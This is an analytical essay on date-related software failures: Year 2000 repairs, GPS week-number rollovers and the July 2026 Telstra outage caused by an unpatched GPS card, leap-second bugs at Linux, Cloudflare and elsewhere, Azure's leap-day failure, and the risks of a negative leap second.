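The most obvious explanation for why countries that did little repair work had few failures is that they depended less on computers. Paraguay's water and electricity systems were largely manual, and Chinese factories that passed the date as smoothly as General Motors in Detroit had much less automation. John Hamre, the US deputy defence secretary, said the Pentagon's analysts might have assumed that other countries did business the way Americans did. Lower dependence on computers explains the results well for Paraguay and fairly well for Russia, but less well for Italy and South Korea, which were industrial economies. Some analysts also told the committee that Britain, Canada, Denmark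 and the Netherlands had spent about as much per head as the United States. The comparison therefore has few examples of the countries it most needs, which are highly computerised ones that did very little.

Repairs also spread across borders. When a software company issues a patch, customers in countries with no Year 2000 programme can install it too. Motorola helped its Asian suppliers look for faults and paid overtime to support paging and radio networks in Italy. About 120 countries attended the first United Nations meeting in December 1998, and Koskinen thought half the delegates weren't sure why they were there. More than 170 countries attended in June 1999, and nearly all had started a serious national effort by then. Quiggin reports, without endorsing, the suggestion that "some form of herd immunity" protected those who had done nothing. That comparison suits a packaged product with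 one maker, but not a payroll program that a company wrote for itself 20 years earlier, because no outsider would have been repairing it.

Other places worked around the date problem. Many organisations abroad set their clocks back, and the committee believed that most fixes outside the United States were of this kind and would need permanent repair later. Others switched equipment off. Umpleby (2001) describes a late January meeting where Year 2000 managers discussed how much had been shut down on New Year's Eve. Some machines were vulnerable only at the moment of rollover, so turning them off for a few hours protected them completely. Elsewhere staff ran systems by hand or stood by to restart them, and in Nigeria the telephone companies that were not ready were disconnected. Late starters could do all of this cheaply, so it would not show up as a large repair budget.

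Many failures also went unreported. On the Cooperation Center's official website, 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many there. The committee's own list of glitches has 24 entries for Japan and five for Russia. Japan had more computers, but it may also have had more people willing to report minor problems such as a faulty ticket machine, so these counts are not a sound basis for ranking countries.

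The few available rates suggest that small firms did have failures. The committee listed reports that more than 15% of French small businesses had malfunctions in their finance, personnel or production systems, and surveys that found computer failures in about 5% of private firms in Britain. It had not verified these reports. If they are roughly right, the fault was common among small firms but did little harm, which supports Quiggin's advice for such firms. Guenier (2000), who was on the other side of the dispute and ran Taskforce 2000, which had campaigned for repairs in Britain, makes a similar point in *Y2K aftermath*. He noted that a small company with a broken invoicing program could write its invoices by hand until somebody fixed it.

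"Fix on failure" works only if somebody notices the failure and the harm builds up slowly enough to allow for the repair. The hospital system that miscalculated pregnant women's ages met neither condition. An engineer who had worked on software for medical laboratories in Queensland commented on Quiggin's post that samples are perishable and arrive in very large numbers, so each hour of repair adds to a backlog of tests that may be urgent.

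### Three computers left unrepaired

The closest thing to an experiment is, at best, an anecdote in *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?*, a short explainer that the online magazine Slate ran in early 2000. According to the explainer, one state left three of its computers unrepaired to prove that the repairs mattered, and they shut down when they reached 1 January 2000. The explainer names neither the state nor a source. No original account has come to light, and the Senate committee's list of American glitches includes no such test.

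Even if the story is accurate, its value as evidence depends on how the state chose the machines. If officials picked three at random, three shutdowns would suggest, with 95% confidence, that more than a third of the state's computers would have stopped without repair. If they picked three that they already knew to be faulty, the test showed only that known faults took effect on the expected date. It would also help to know what the machines did, because three office computers that needed restarting would matter far less than a failed power grid.

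Stronger evidence comes from products whose makers had issued a fix before the rollover. CyberCash, which supplied software for card payments, offered merchants a free upgrade. After the rollover, merchants who had not installed it charged some customers twice, according to the Senate committee. In Kazakhstan, systems that controlled air conditioning and lifts in government buildings failed because nobody had installed the manufacturer's upgrades. A small trucking firm in Portland lost access to all its accounting records for the same reason. In each case, we can compare the same product with and without the repair on the same date, so differences in how computerised two countries are don't matter. Merchants who ignore upgrades may be careless in other ways too, but carelessness alone would not have made the software charge a customer twice.

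The clock-advance tests of 1997 and 1998 gave the same kind of evidence before 2000, because plants and reactors that failed in the tests kept running when the date arrived. Thomas also describes faults that engineers found and removed, including one that would have stopped Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missile from firing back. The US Coast Guard found errors that would have made ships lose steering control. Records like these are the basis for concluding that repairs prevented some serious failures, and the comparison between countries adds little.

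### What the comparison cannot settle

Comparing organizations that repaired more with those that repaired less can understate the benefit of repairs, because those with the most to lose repaired the most. In November 1999 the U.S. Department of Commerce judged that energy, finance, telecommunications and transport had invested most, because the rest of the economy relied on them. Schools, health care, smaller businesses and non-critical systems were the least prepared, and the department expected their glitches to have limited effects. Similarly, if doctors give the strongest drug to the sickest patients and those patients end up no healthier than the others, the drug may still have worked.

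A fairer comparison would need similar places that repaired different amounts for reasons unrelated to their risk. Alabama comes close. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Most States Ready to Confront Millennium Bug* (1999) put it at 57% ready in mid-December, when the next lowest state was at 85%. An official blamed a change of governor that January, after which the state had to start from scratch. An election result has little to do with how many faulty programs a state owns, so a careful count of failures in Alabama and its neighbours would have helped show whether repairs prevented them. The Senate committee's list of American glitches includes nothing from Alabama, but the committee compiled it from news reports and similar sources, so it may have missed failures there.

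Better data on outcomes would still not show how many failures the repairs prevented. Suppose one country has 1,000 vital systems with a serious date fault and repairs 990 of them, while another has 20 such systems and repairs ten. Each country sees ten failures, but the repairs prevented 990 failures in the first and ten in the second. Now suppose the first country had only ten serious faults, and its engineers missed all ten while repairing 990 systems that would have worked anyway. It would again see ten failures, but the repairs would have prevented none. To tell these cases apart, somebody would have to check the repair records and count the faults that engineers actually found, and how bad each would have been.

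Nobody made this comparison on any significant scale. Almost ten years later, Slate could find no government, private or academic body that had looked into the episode since the Senate committee closed, and Quiggin knows of almost no serious peer-reviewed research on it. Umpleby had expected academic interest to rise dramatically in January 2000, but it fell along with press coverage, and organisations began to disband the teams that had the records.

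Defenders of the spending, including Logan and Guenier, often compared it to fire insurance, which people don't regret buying when their house doesn't burn down. The comparison is a fair answer to anyone who calls the decision foolish because little went wrong, since in 1997 no one knew how the systems would behave. But a buyer can still pay too much for insurance. Guenier partly conceded this, writing that perhaps the bug was less of a threat than it seemed and perhaps companies did spend too much. Quiggin and the programmers who replied to him agreed that critical systems needed repair, but argued about the money spent on everything else.

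Hundreds of systems failed in the first weeks of 2000, but their effects stayed local and caused no wider collapse. This shows that the systems people depend on were less tightly linked than many had feared.

A trouble-free January 2000 shows that a machine did not need repair only if the machine handled the new date unrepaired. An old, unrepaired cash register with its clock set correctly passed a real test when it rang up a sale on 1 January. A machine that its owner switched off at 11 p.m. and restarted in the morning was only partly tested, because it was off when the year changed. A machine with its clock set back ran just as smoothly as the others but was not tested at all, because its clock had not yet reached 2000.

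## GPS week-number rollovers from 1999 to 2026

The week counter in the GPS signal returned to zero in August 1999 and April 2019, and will do so again in November 2038. Each time, a receiver with badly written software can set its date back nearly 20 years. Many receivers also have their own rollover date, which few owners know. In July 2026, a receiver almost four years past its own rollover date triggered an outage across the network of Telstra, Australia's largest telecoms company.

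### A week number with ten binary digits

GPS, the US Global Positioning System, broadcasts the date as a week number and a time within the week, counted from midnight between 5 and 6 January 1980. The US government's page *GPS Week Number Rollover* explains that the main civil signal gives the week in 10 binary digits, which can hold the numbers 0 to 1,023. The number therefore returns to zero every 1,024 weeks, or about 19.6 years. This happened on the night of 21–22 August 1999 and at 23:59:42 UTC on 6 April 2019. (GPS time leaves out leap seconds, so by 2019 it was 18 seconds ahead of UTC.) The next rollover is on the night of 20–21 November 2038, ten months after the Unix limit.

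On Wednesday 8 July 2026, the full GPS week count was 2,426. The broadcast counter had rolled over twice, so the satellites sent 378 and receivers had to add back 2,048. A receiver one cycle behind adds only 1,024, gets week 1,402, and reports the date as Wednesday 22 November 2006.

The error is a whole number of weeks, so the weekday and time of day are right. Someone who glances at the clock on an affected machine but not at the year will see nothing wrong.

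### Each receiver's own rollover date

The signal does not include the number of past cycles, so the receiver's firmware, the software stored in the device, has to work it out. A common method uses a pivot date, often one close to the day the manufacturer wrote the firmware. The receiver takes the first date on or after the pivot that matches the broadcast week number. This is windowing, as in the Year 2000 repairs, with a window of 1,024 weeks instead of 100 years. If P is the full week number of the pivot and w is the broadcast number, the receiver calculates

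P + ((w − P) mod 1,024)

where "mod 1,024" means adding or subtracting 1,024 until the result lies between 0 and 1,023.

The type of GPS card that failed at Telstra is one example. Hochstein (2026), in *Thoughts on the July 8th Telestra outage report*, found a notice giving its rollover date as 18 September 2022. Counting back 1,024 weeks puts the pivot at 2 February 2003, in week 1,204. On 17 September 2022 the satellites broadcast week number 179, and the formula correctly gave 1,204 + 1,023 = 2,227. A day later they broadcast 180, and the formula gave 1,204 + 0, which set the date back to 2 February 2003. By July 2026 they were broadcasting 378, and the formula gave 1,204 + 198 = 1,402, the week in November 2006.

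A pivot lets a receiver handle the system's own rollovers correctly, including the one in April 2019, but the receiver then fails on another date. That date depends on when the firmware was prepared and is not on any public calendar. A time server described by Microsemi (2015) jumped from 3 May 2015 to 17 September 1995. Some clocks made by SEL, which supplies equipment to electricity companies, failed in September 2024 unless their owners had updated the firmware. MOBATIME's *GPS Week Number Rollover 2025* lists clocks with rollover dates in September and December 2025.

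Owners could not always look up the date when their receiver would roll over. *Motorola Oncore 1024 Week Roll*, a table of these dates for one family of receivers, warns that Motorola did not always publish the base dates of its firmware. Some of the base dates in the table come from engineering samples, and it is offered only as a guide. Even manufacturers can confuse a receiver's rollover date with that of the GPS system. A notice from Rockwell Automation says that devices with the 10-bit counter will next roll over on 27 September 2036. That is two years too early for the GPS system, but it is the last good day that Trimble (2017) gave for the new firmware of its Condor receivers, so Rockwell was probably describing the receiver inside its own product. Trimble's date implies a pivot in February 2017, the year of its bulletin. The old firmware would have rolled over on 7 April 2019, so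 the update gave customers about 17 and a half more years.

Products with different names can share a rollover date because their makers buy receiver chips from the same suppliers. *S200 / S250 / S300 syncservers will experience GPS rollover* (Sommars, 2022), an August 2022 post to a mailing list about precise clocks, passed on a bulletin saying that a range of time servers built since 2007 would roll over on 18 September 2022 because of a chip made by Furuno. Telstra's server came from the same manufacturer and had the same rollover date. A Cisco notice about modems with dates 7,168 days out also uses an example from that weekend, though it does not name the chip.

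Software that reads the receiver can add its own error. Older versions of GPSD, a free program that passes GPS time to computers, contained a bug that would subtract 1,024 from the week number on 24 October 2021 and send clocks back to March 2002, even though no GPS counter rolled over that day. A later note on *GPS Week Number Rollover* urged network operators to update GPSD.

Newer GPS signals carry the week number in 13 bits, enough for 8,192 weeks, or 157 years. The first cycle lasts until 6 January 2137, so receivers that use the longer number will not need a pivot before then. Receivers that read only the older civil signal do not benefit, because it still carries the week in 10 bits.

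### August 1999 and April 2019

In August 1999 far fewer machines depended on GPS for the date. The best-known problem was that some older car navigation units in Japan stopped working properly.

Manufacturers had two decades to prepare for the 2019 rollover, and several tested their products. Honeywell's *Service Information Letter Briefing GPS Week Rollover* (2019) announced two letters telling aircraft operators how its satellite navigation units had done in rollover tests. SEL (2019) used simulated GPS signals to check its clocks against future rollovers, a clock-advance test done through the antenna. Microsemi's *GPS Week Rollover Application Note* describes the same method and adds that a sound test plan must cover more than the system's own rollover date. Trimble had announced its new firmware in 2017.

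Most receivers handled the 6 April rollover without trouble. New York City's private wireless network, which carried data from police number-plate readers and let staff control traffic lights remotely, was down for days. Airlines delayed or cancelled flights of some Boeing 777s and 787s whose navigation equipment needed an update. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology had trouble with its weather balloons, which use GPS to measure the wind. In each case a fix was available or soon followed, and the owners' main failing was not applying one.

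Equipment that worked normally on the night of the April 2019 rollover was safe until 2038 only if its receiver had a later pivot window or a longer counter. A card of the type Telstra used would have worked normally that night and failed three and a half years later.

### How Telstra's server came to rely on its own GPS card

Computers on a network usually set their clocks through the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which arranges time servers in levels called strata. Stratum 0 is a reference such as an atomic clock or a GPS receiver. Stratum 1 servers take their time directly from stratum 0, stratum 2 servers from stratum 1, and so on. This account of Telstra's system comes mainly from Technology Audit Partners' *Findings Report on the July 8th Telstra Outage* (2026), an external investigation that Telstra commissioned and published on 2 September. Senators questioned whether a firm chosen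 by Telstra would be independent enough, but its report is more critical of the company than Telstra's own evidence had been.

In the 2010 design, three stratum 1 servers at Australia's National Measurement Institute supplied two stratum 2 servers, one in Sydney and one in Melbourne. These supplied stratum 3 servers in Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, which gave the time to the mobile network's equipment. Each stratum 3 server had two sources.

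In 2020 Telstra replaced the hardware with SSU 2000 units and weakened the design. A stratum 2 server could no longer supply time to the stratum 3 server in the same chassis, so Melbourne's stratum 3 server depended on Sydney alone. Telstra also enabled peering, which let servers take time from any suitable server they could find, whereas the old design had fixed the source for each server. Each unit had a GPS card that could serve as a backup, but staff would have to switch to it by hand.

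The Melbourne stratum 3 server was never meant to determine the date. Telstra's chief executive, Vicki Brady, told senators that it "is not the authority on time and date," according to iTnews' *Telstra broke its network with undocumented time fix*.

In October 2025 the Melbourne server began losing its connection to Sydney several times a day. According to an incident report, it had dropped to stratum 5, which meant it was taking its time from a stratum 4 machine, one of the clients that the timing servers were supposed to supply. The servers had started to form a loop, in which clocks that looked independent were copying one another. The staff who handled the incident did not recognise this and connected the server to its GPS card, which stopped the alarms and made Melbourne a stratum 1 source, the same stratum as the National Measurement Institute. The investigators found no evidence of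 a design review. Nobody traced the fault in the Sydney link, and Telstra did not properly document the change.

### The restart and the spread of the 2006 date

On the night of 7–8 July 2026, technicians replaced the Melbourne chassis because one of its backup power feeds had failed. They powered it up at 2:50 a.m. (Telstra first gave the time as 3:38 and corrected it on 2 September.) The GPS card restarted and calculated a date in November 2006, which the server began to send out. Telstra had put the work in its highest risk category, but the procedure did not include checking the server's date afterwards.

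An NTP machine with several time sources compares them and favours those that agree. If one of three servers gives the year as 2006 and two give it as 2026, the machine keeps to 2026. This protects against errors only when the sources make them independently, and at Telstra they did not. Machines that took their time from Melbourne had become stratum 2, the same level as the intended servers in Sydney and Melbourne, and peering allowed them to pass the wrong date to others. The proper stratum 2 server in Melbourne was off because it sat in the chassis that the technicians had replaced. As more clocks copied the wrong date, a majority of the available sources came to agree on 2006, and equipment across the network accepted it.

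At around 4 a.m., units that register and track phones on the network began to reset. The remaining units could not handle all the phones trying to reconnect. Another system wrote the wrong date into records for about 30,000 blocks of internet addresses, and phones using those addresses could not connect even where there was spare capacity.

Security certificates, the digital documents machines use to prove their identity, also failed. A certificate is valid only between two dates, so a machine whose clock is set to 2006 treats one issued in 2025 as not yet valid. TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week* (2026), which reprints a trade newsletter's report of the Senate hearing, says that certificates became invalid and devices failed to register. The external investigators do not mention certificates, so it is unclear how much of the outage the certificate failures explain.

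Telstra noticed a surge of timing alarms at 4:20 a.m. but did not isolate the Melbourne server until 7:11, after it had sent out the wrong date for four hours and 21 minutes. Staff normally checked alarms from the timing servers only during business hours. That night the support staff could not find a record of the maintenance or the right people to call, and the two main timing engineers were on a compulsory rest break after their shift. UTS's *A timing glitch was behind Telstra's nationwide outage* (2026) relayed an early newspaper report, based on two internal sources, that a faulty update had reset the clocks, but the problem was actually an update that nobody had installed.

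Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, reported that 8.8 million people were affected. In her evidence of 17 July, *Triple Zero Senate Inquiry, opening statement from Vicki Brady*, Brady said that about 45% of calls and data sessions were affected at the peak. Regional trains in Victoria stopped, and small businesses could not take card payments. Most services were back by 10 a.m., and Telstra fixed the last faults on 11 July.

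Calls to Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number, were also affected. By Telstra's corrected figures, 59,321 connected and 611 ended in an error. The fault came from the same configuration but needed its own fix, which Telstra did not apply until 10:38 the next morning. At the hearing, when the count was still 604, Telstra said that 172 of those callers had got through on a rival's network, which leaves 432 who had not. Telstra carried out a welfare check for every failed call and passed 144 cases to the police because it could not reach the caller. Neither Telstra nor the police reported any serious harm.

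### An update that became necessary

Telstra knew that the card needed an update. Accounts of the same Senate hearing give different dates for the warnings:

| Report of the hearing | First warning or record | Later ones |
|---|---|---|
| Country News | November 2020 | January 2026 |
| iTnews | 2020 | 2022 |
| CommsDay, reprinted by TelSoc | 2022 | January 2026 |
| Information Age | "November 2000" | September 2022, January 2026 |

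The year 2000 is almost certainly a misprint for 2020. The SSU 2000 did not exist in 2000, if iTnews is right that the product is about 24 years old. The other dates are consistent. Country News' *Warnings ignored over $30k part that crippled Telstra* reports, from the evidence of Telstra executive Gerard Tracey, that the supplier warned of the rollover in November 2020. Telstra logged the issue in September 2022, the month the card passed its date, and the local supplier sent a reminder in January 2026. Neither Brady's opening statement nor the external report gives any dates, so this order depends on journalists' notes of what witnesses said.

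Telstra's staff had considered the update and decided against it. Brady said that the update concerned a feature Telstra was not using, and that every software update carries some risk. For 2020 and 2022 this was reasonable, because the server took its date from Sydney. A GPS card with the wrong year could do no harm, but an update might have disrupted a working timing server.

The decision was based on the assumption that the card was idle, which the October 2025 repair made false. Nobody connected the repair to the decision. The people who changed the configuration apparently did not look up the old risk assessment, and the assessment contained no record of the change. When Senator Ross Cadell asked whether a design change should prompt a review of the risk, Brady agreed and said, "The control did not work."

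According to Information Age, Telstra was reminded about the update in January 2026 and again decided not to install it. This is the hardest part to excuse, because if the investigators are right that staff connected the card in October 2025, it had been setting the date for part of Australia's largest mobile network for about three months. iTnews reported that the change came "at some point in the past six months", which could put it after the reminder. The investigators' date is more reliable, since they had access to Telstra's records and staff and tie the change to a specific incident.

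### Why the fault waited for a restart

When engineers connected the card in October 2025, it was three years past its rollover date. If it had been using its pivot then, it would have reported a date in February or March 2006, and the network would have had its outage in October 2025. The card must have had the right date, or the server must have got it from somewhere else.

The external report does not explain this and states only that the card reset on power-up and used the previous cycle. Most likely, the card had been running since before September 2022. A receiver that has the correct date can keep it by adding one week at a time, and needs the pivot only when it starts up without a date. Alternatively, staff or another server may have set the date, and the card may have supplied only the exact time within the week. Either way, the correct cycle was held in working memory, and switching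 off the power erased it. Some receivers apply the pivot all the time and so fail on the day itself, as the time server did at midnight on 3 May 2015.

The trigger at Telstra was a restart at any time after 17 September 2022, and it could do damage only while the network was using the card. The fault stayed hidden because the machine stayed on, whereas a counter that overflows after 49.7 days can stay hidden because people restart the machine too often. The Telstra machine was probably never exposed to the trigger during its nine months as a time source, from October 2025 to July 2026, so that period gave no evidence of what would happen when the power went off.

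If this account is right, a test would have been easy after September 2022, because the real satellites were already broadcasting the week numbers that caused the error. Without a GPS simulator, an engineer could have connected a card of the same type to an antenna, turned it off and on, and read the year.

The servers in Sydney and Perth were of the same type and had not received the update either. They kept the right date because they still followed the original design. Telstra had servers in three cities, and it correctly stressed at the hearing that a lack of geographic redundancy had not caused the outage. But if staff had applied the October repair at all three sites, a power cut or maintenance could have reset the date at each one to 2006.

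### Findings and the regulator

Brady told senators that the maintenance team had followed the correct procedures, and that the outage might not have happened if Telstra had installed the update or documented the change. The external investigators judged the procedure itself inadequate for work of that risk, and found that Telstra had no master record of how its timing servers should be configured. They also faulted Telstra for not listing timekeeping among the functions whose failure can bring down the whole network. Some staff told them that tight budgets had limited the responsible engineers' choices. The investigators had no documents to confirm this but thought it fitted the circumstances.

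Telstra accepted the findings. It says in *What we've learned from the external investigation of our July outage* that it has moved services off the old timing servers at all three sites and is reviewing how it handles notices from suppliers. That review may matter more than the replacement hardware, because the new equipment will also have limits that only the supplier knows about.

The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) is investigating whether Telstra maintained its network adequately and properly notified customers and the authorities of the outage. It had announced no findings by early October 2026, and its previous major case suggests that they may take a while. ACMA did not begin court proceedings over an Optus outage of September 2025 until July 2026 (ACMA, 2026). The Senate inquiry's final report criticised these delays and, according to Information Age's *Triple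 Zero should be taken out of Telstra's hands*, recommended that a new public body take over answering emergency calls, which Telstra and its predecessor have done since 1961.

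## Leap seconds and leap days

The Unix limit will arrive once, and the GPS week counter rolls over about once every 20 years. Leap seconds have been far more frequent. Timekeepers added 27 of them to UTC between June 1972 and December 2016. Repeated exposure to much the same trigger did not prevent later failures. The 25th leap second stopped websites and delayed flights, and the 27th broke a service that had been running normally a moment before.

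### Why the world added 27 seconds

A day of atomic time is 86,400 seconds of fixed length, but the Earth's rotation does not take exactly that long. The length of the atomic second is based on the average day of roughly the nineteenth century, and the Earth has since slowed a little, so time measured by its rotation, called UT1, tends to fall behind atomic time.

UTC runs at the atomic rate, but since 1972 timekeepers have added a second whenever its gap from UT1 approached 0.9 seconds, usually at the end of June or December, according to Discover's *Timekeepers Ditch Leap Second Over Concerns of Digital Chaos*. They added 27 between the start of 1972 and the end of 2016, an average of one every 20 months. Spread over the 16,437 days in that period, those 27 seconds make the average day about 1.6 milliseconds longer than 86,400 atomic seconds. Leap seconds would therefore be needed even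 if the Earth stopped slowing, just as a clock that loses a steady minute a week needs regular correction.

The intervals between leap seconds were uneven because the Earth's rotation speeds up and slows down, partly because of movements in its core. There was no leap second for seven years after the one at the end of 1998, and there has been none since the end of 2016. The international service that monitors the rotation announces each leap second only about six months ahead, so programmers cannot write future dates into their software as they can with leap days.

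During a leap second, UTC reads 23:59:60. Unix time leaves out leap seconds, so it has no number for that reading, and Linux repeats a second instead. Midnight at the start of 1 July 2012 was 1,341,100,800 in Unix time. Linux machines reached that number, stepped back to 1,341,100,799, and counted that second again. This breaks the assumption in some programs that time never runs backwards, and the effects depend on what the program was doing.

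Getting through a leap second without failing is evidence that the software a machine was running that night can handle one. This evidence becomes less useful as the software changes. An unchanged machine that has passed five leap seconds will very likely pass a sixth. But a large website may replace nearly all its code in the three years between two leap seconds, in which case its earlier successes were effectively those of a different system.

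### The night of 30 June 2012

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps two clocks. One shows the date and time and can be set forwards or backwards. The other only counts upwards from when the machine started. A separate part of the kernel, the high-resolution timer code, wakes programs at the times they specify. Many programs specify a date and time, so the timer code keeps its own copy of the difference between the two clocks to convert between them.

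When the leap second came, the kernel set the date-and-time clock back by one second but did not update the timer code's copy, which was then one second ahead. Suppose that the time was 00:00:10.0 and a database set a timer to sleep until 00:00:10.1. The timer code's copy of the clock already read 00:00:11.0, so the code treated the deadline as 0.9 seconds past and woke the database at once. The database found no work to do, set a timer for another tenth of a second, and woke at once again. Any program that waited for less than a second at a time could fall into this loop and keep a processor at full load while doing no useful work.

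The German hosting company Hetzner told its customers that power use in its data centres had jumped by about one megawatt that night. The kernel did not correct the error on its own. Administrators found that they could stop it by setting the machine's clock to the time it already showed, which made the kernel refresh the timer code's copy. Restarting the machine also worked.

Java programs and the MySQL database were badly affected. Reddit, the discussion site, went down and blamed Java and Cassandra, a database written in Java. Mediasat lists Foursquare, LinkedIn and Yelp among other platforms that have had outages after leap seconds. The most visible effects were in Australia, where midnight UTC fell at 10 a.m. on a Sunday. The check-in system that Qantas used failed, and Amadeus, the travel technology company that ran it, attributed the failure to the Linux fault. Airport staff had to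 check passengers in by hand, and the press reported more than 400 delayed flights.

### Whether earlier leap seconds had tested the code

The Linux kernel used to notify its timer code of leap seconds. Developers removed that step in July 2007 because it could make a machine lock up. They wrote in the note on the change that no timer would ever fire early and that, at worst, a timer might fire one second late after a second was removed from UTC. Timers fired early in 2012, even though the developers knew the code well and had considered this exact case.

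The 23 leap seconds before 2007 could not have exposed the fault, which was introduced that year. Only one leap second came between that change and June 2012, at the end of 2008, and it was a poor test. Most large companies' servers were still running older kernels. The loop also depended on programs being able to ask the kernel directly to wait until a given date and time, using a mechanism called a futex that Java and MySQL use heavily. Linux gained that option in version 2.6.28, released about a week before the leap second, so hardly any working server can have had it.

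Although the 2012 leap second was the 25th, it was therefore the first to occur with both the old mistake and the new feature in place. The 2008 leap second had triggered a different fault. Some Linux machines froze because the kernel tried to log a message about the leap second while holding a lock that the logging code needed. Developers fixed that fault, and in March 2012, before the next leap second, they removed another fault that could have frozen a machine as it prepared for a leap second. They missed the timer fault, which was not fixed until July.

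### What the time servers did in 2015

The next leap second, on 30 June 2015, caused less disruption. In *Network Timing and the 2015 Leap Second*, Veitch and Vijayalayan (2016) compared replies from 176 public servers at stratum 1, the level nearest the reference clocks, with their own accurate timestamps. Only 61% of the servers had no detectable leap-second error.

That leaves about 69 servers with errors. Some errors were in the clocks themselves, and others were in the NTP messages, which include a two-bit flag to warn of a coming leap second. Some errors lasted for days or weeks.

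Public NTP servers exist to give the right time, and their operators had three decades of experience with the protocol, but many servers still had errors around the leap second of 2015. The event has a reputation as a quiet one because a one-second error in a public server rarely stops anything. Clients often compare several servers and ignore the one that disagrees, and people do not notice a second. Without Veitch and Vijayalayan's measurements, most of these errors would have gone into the operating record as successes. The 61% of servers in which they found no error is also an upper limit on the share that worked correctly, since outside measurements can miss errors.

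### Cloudflare at the start of 2017

The 27th leap second occurred at the end of 2016. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, ran its own software for the domain name system (DNS), which turns website names into numerical addresses. For some names, this software had to query other servers, and it timed their responses so that it could favour the faster ones.

The software timed each answer by subtracting the clock time when it sent the question from the time when the answer arrived. Answers normally took a few milliseconds. If the clock stepped back one second during a 5-millisecond wait, the result was 5 − 1,000 = −995 milliseconds. The software averaged many measurements, so one bad value had little effect, but a few could make the average negative. The next time it chose a server, it passed this average as the upper limit to a function that picks random numbers.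 The function accepts only a positive limit and aborted the operation when it got a negative one.

Cloudflare's program already substituted a default when the number was exactly zero. Engineers fixed the bug by changing one character, so that the check covered "zero or less". They patched the most affected machines within 90 minutes and finished rolling out the fix worldwide by 06:45 UTC. At the peak, about 0.2% of DNS queries failed.

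That small share affects how to interpret earlier leap seconds that passed without failures. Besides the leap second, a machine needed enough questions in progress at the instant of the step to turn the average negative, and then a further question that used the average. A machine with little traffic could have had the same fault through any number of leap seconds and never failed. The trigger depends partly on the calendar and partly on rare timing.

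The backward step could do harm only because the program measured a duration with a clock that people and programs can reset. Operating systems also provide a clock that only counts up, which is meant for measuring durations. Go, the programming language Cloudflare had used for the software, began using that clock for durations automatically in August 2017.

### Spreading the second over a day

Google had been avoiding the problem since 2008 by a method called smearing. Its time servers run slightly slow for many hours, which spreads the extra second over that period instead of repeating a second. In a 24-hour smear, from noon to noon, the clock counts 86,400 seconds while 86,401 real seconds pass, so each second on the clock is about 11.6 microseconds too long. The clock never shows a 61st second or steps backwards. It differs from UTC by up to half a second in the middle of the smear, but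 this affects few programs.

For the leap second at the end of 2016, Google spread the change over 20 hours and Amazon over 24, both centred on midnight UTC. At 10:00 UTC on 1 January 2017, Google's clocks were back on UTC, while Amazon's had two hours left and were still 83 milliseconds (2/24 of a second) ahead. That is a long time when two systems compare timestamps to decide which of two events came first. A machine that takes its time partly from a smeared source and partly from an ordinary one can also end up matching neither. BIPM's *Draft Resolutions of the General Conference on Weights and Measures* (2026), written at the body that maintains UTC, gives such inconsistencies as one reason for ending leap seconds.

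Smearing protects computers well, but a perfect record behind a smeared server doesn't show that a computer can handle a leap second. The computer never encounters the trigger, and it might still loop or crash if someone connected it to an ordinary time source. Similarly, the hospital laboratory system whose clock ran 28 years behind got through the start of 2000 without its clock reaching that date.

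### Microsoft's leap day

Leap days have been part of the calendar for two thousand years, and anyone can calculate their dates centuries ahead. The leap day on 29 February 2012, four months before the Linux failure, stopped much of Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

Azure rents out virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on shared physical servers. When a virtual machine started, a program inside it called the guest agent created a security certificate valid for a year. The agent set the expiry date by adding one to the year in the current date, which works on every day except 29 February. From midnight UTC on 29 February 2012, this gave an expiry date of 29 February 2013, which does not exist, so the agent could not create the certificate and shut down.

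A second program, on the physical server, waited 25 minutes for the agent to report. When no report came, it restarted the virtual machine's operating system and tried again. After three failures, or 75 minutes, it reported the server's hardware as broken. Azure's control software then moved the virtual machines to healthy servers, as designed. There they again failed to create certificates, and the control software began to mark those servers as broken too. Automatic recovery assumes that faults strike servers one at a time, and here it spread a common-cause failure from server to server until a safety limit stopped it.

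Microsoft stopped customers worldwide from managing their services while it prepared a fix. Most of Azure was working again by early afternoon UTC, but a hurried repair to a few clusters included incompatible network software and disconnected virtual machines that had been running normally. The last of those clusters recovered about 34 hours after the first failure.

Azure went on general sale in February 2010, so 29 February 2012 was its first leap day as a commercial service. Two years of starting virtual machines every day had tested the certificate code many times, but never on a leap day. A test with the clock set forward to 29 February would have found the fault at once. Leap-day failures have continued. On 29 February 2024, self-service fuel pumps across New Zealand stopped accepting cards.

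Developers therefore seem able to miss a trigger that is neither rare nor obscure. They all knew about 29 February, and anyone checking that line of code for leap-day errors would have seen the mistake.

### The second that nobody has removed

The rules also allow timekeepers to remove a second. De Jorge's *Scientists vote to abolish leap seconds by 2027* describes this negative leap second, in which clocks would skip from 23:59:58 to 00:00:00. One would be needed if the Earth turned fast enough for UT1 to run ahead of UTC by nearly a second. None has been needed so far, but the Earth has sped up in recent years. In March 2025 a workshop that included experts on the Earth's rotation put the chance of needing a negative leap second by 2035 at 30%.

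The 27 positive leap seconds give very little evidence of how software would handle a negative one. NTP's flag has a value that announces a 59-second minute, and Linux has code to skip a second, but no public time service has ever needed to use either. The effects of removing a second would also differ from those of adding one. The 2012 Linux fault would have made timers fire a second late instead of early, so no machine would have looped. Cloudflare's method would have timed a 5-millisecond answer at 1,005 milliseconds, which is believable, so the program would have accepted it and marked a good server as slow without raising an error. A job set for exactly 23:59:59 might never run. Some programs that have handled all 27 positive leap seconds would therefore fail on a negative one, while some that a positive leap second breaks would run normally.

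Patrizia Tavella, who directs the time department at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), has said of a negative leap second that "the problems it could create are without precedent", according to IBTimes Australia's *World's Timekeepers Vote to Scrap Leap Seconds*. That is less true of a single machine than of the whole world at once, because an engineer can put one machine on an isolated network and send it a false announcement. The obstacle is the number of machines to test. Setnam Shemar of Britain's National Physical Laboratory said that some software had never been tested for a negative leap second, and that checking systems around the world would be expensive for companies. BIPM's draft resolution of January 2026 estimated that the industries concerned would have to spend about as much as they had on the millennium bug. The comparison is loose, because the resolution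 gave no figure or method and estimates of Year 2000 spending range from $200 billion to $500 billion for all industries together.

Nobody knows how bad a negative leap second would be. The fears may be too high, because positive leap seconds since 2012 have caused outages that lasted hours and stayed within particular companies, and a negative one might do the same. But this inference has the weakness just described, since it uses the record of one trigger to predict the effects of another. We therefore can't tell from the record whether the fears are too high or too low.

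### The vote to stop

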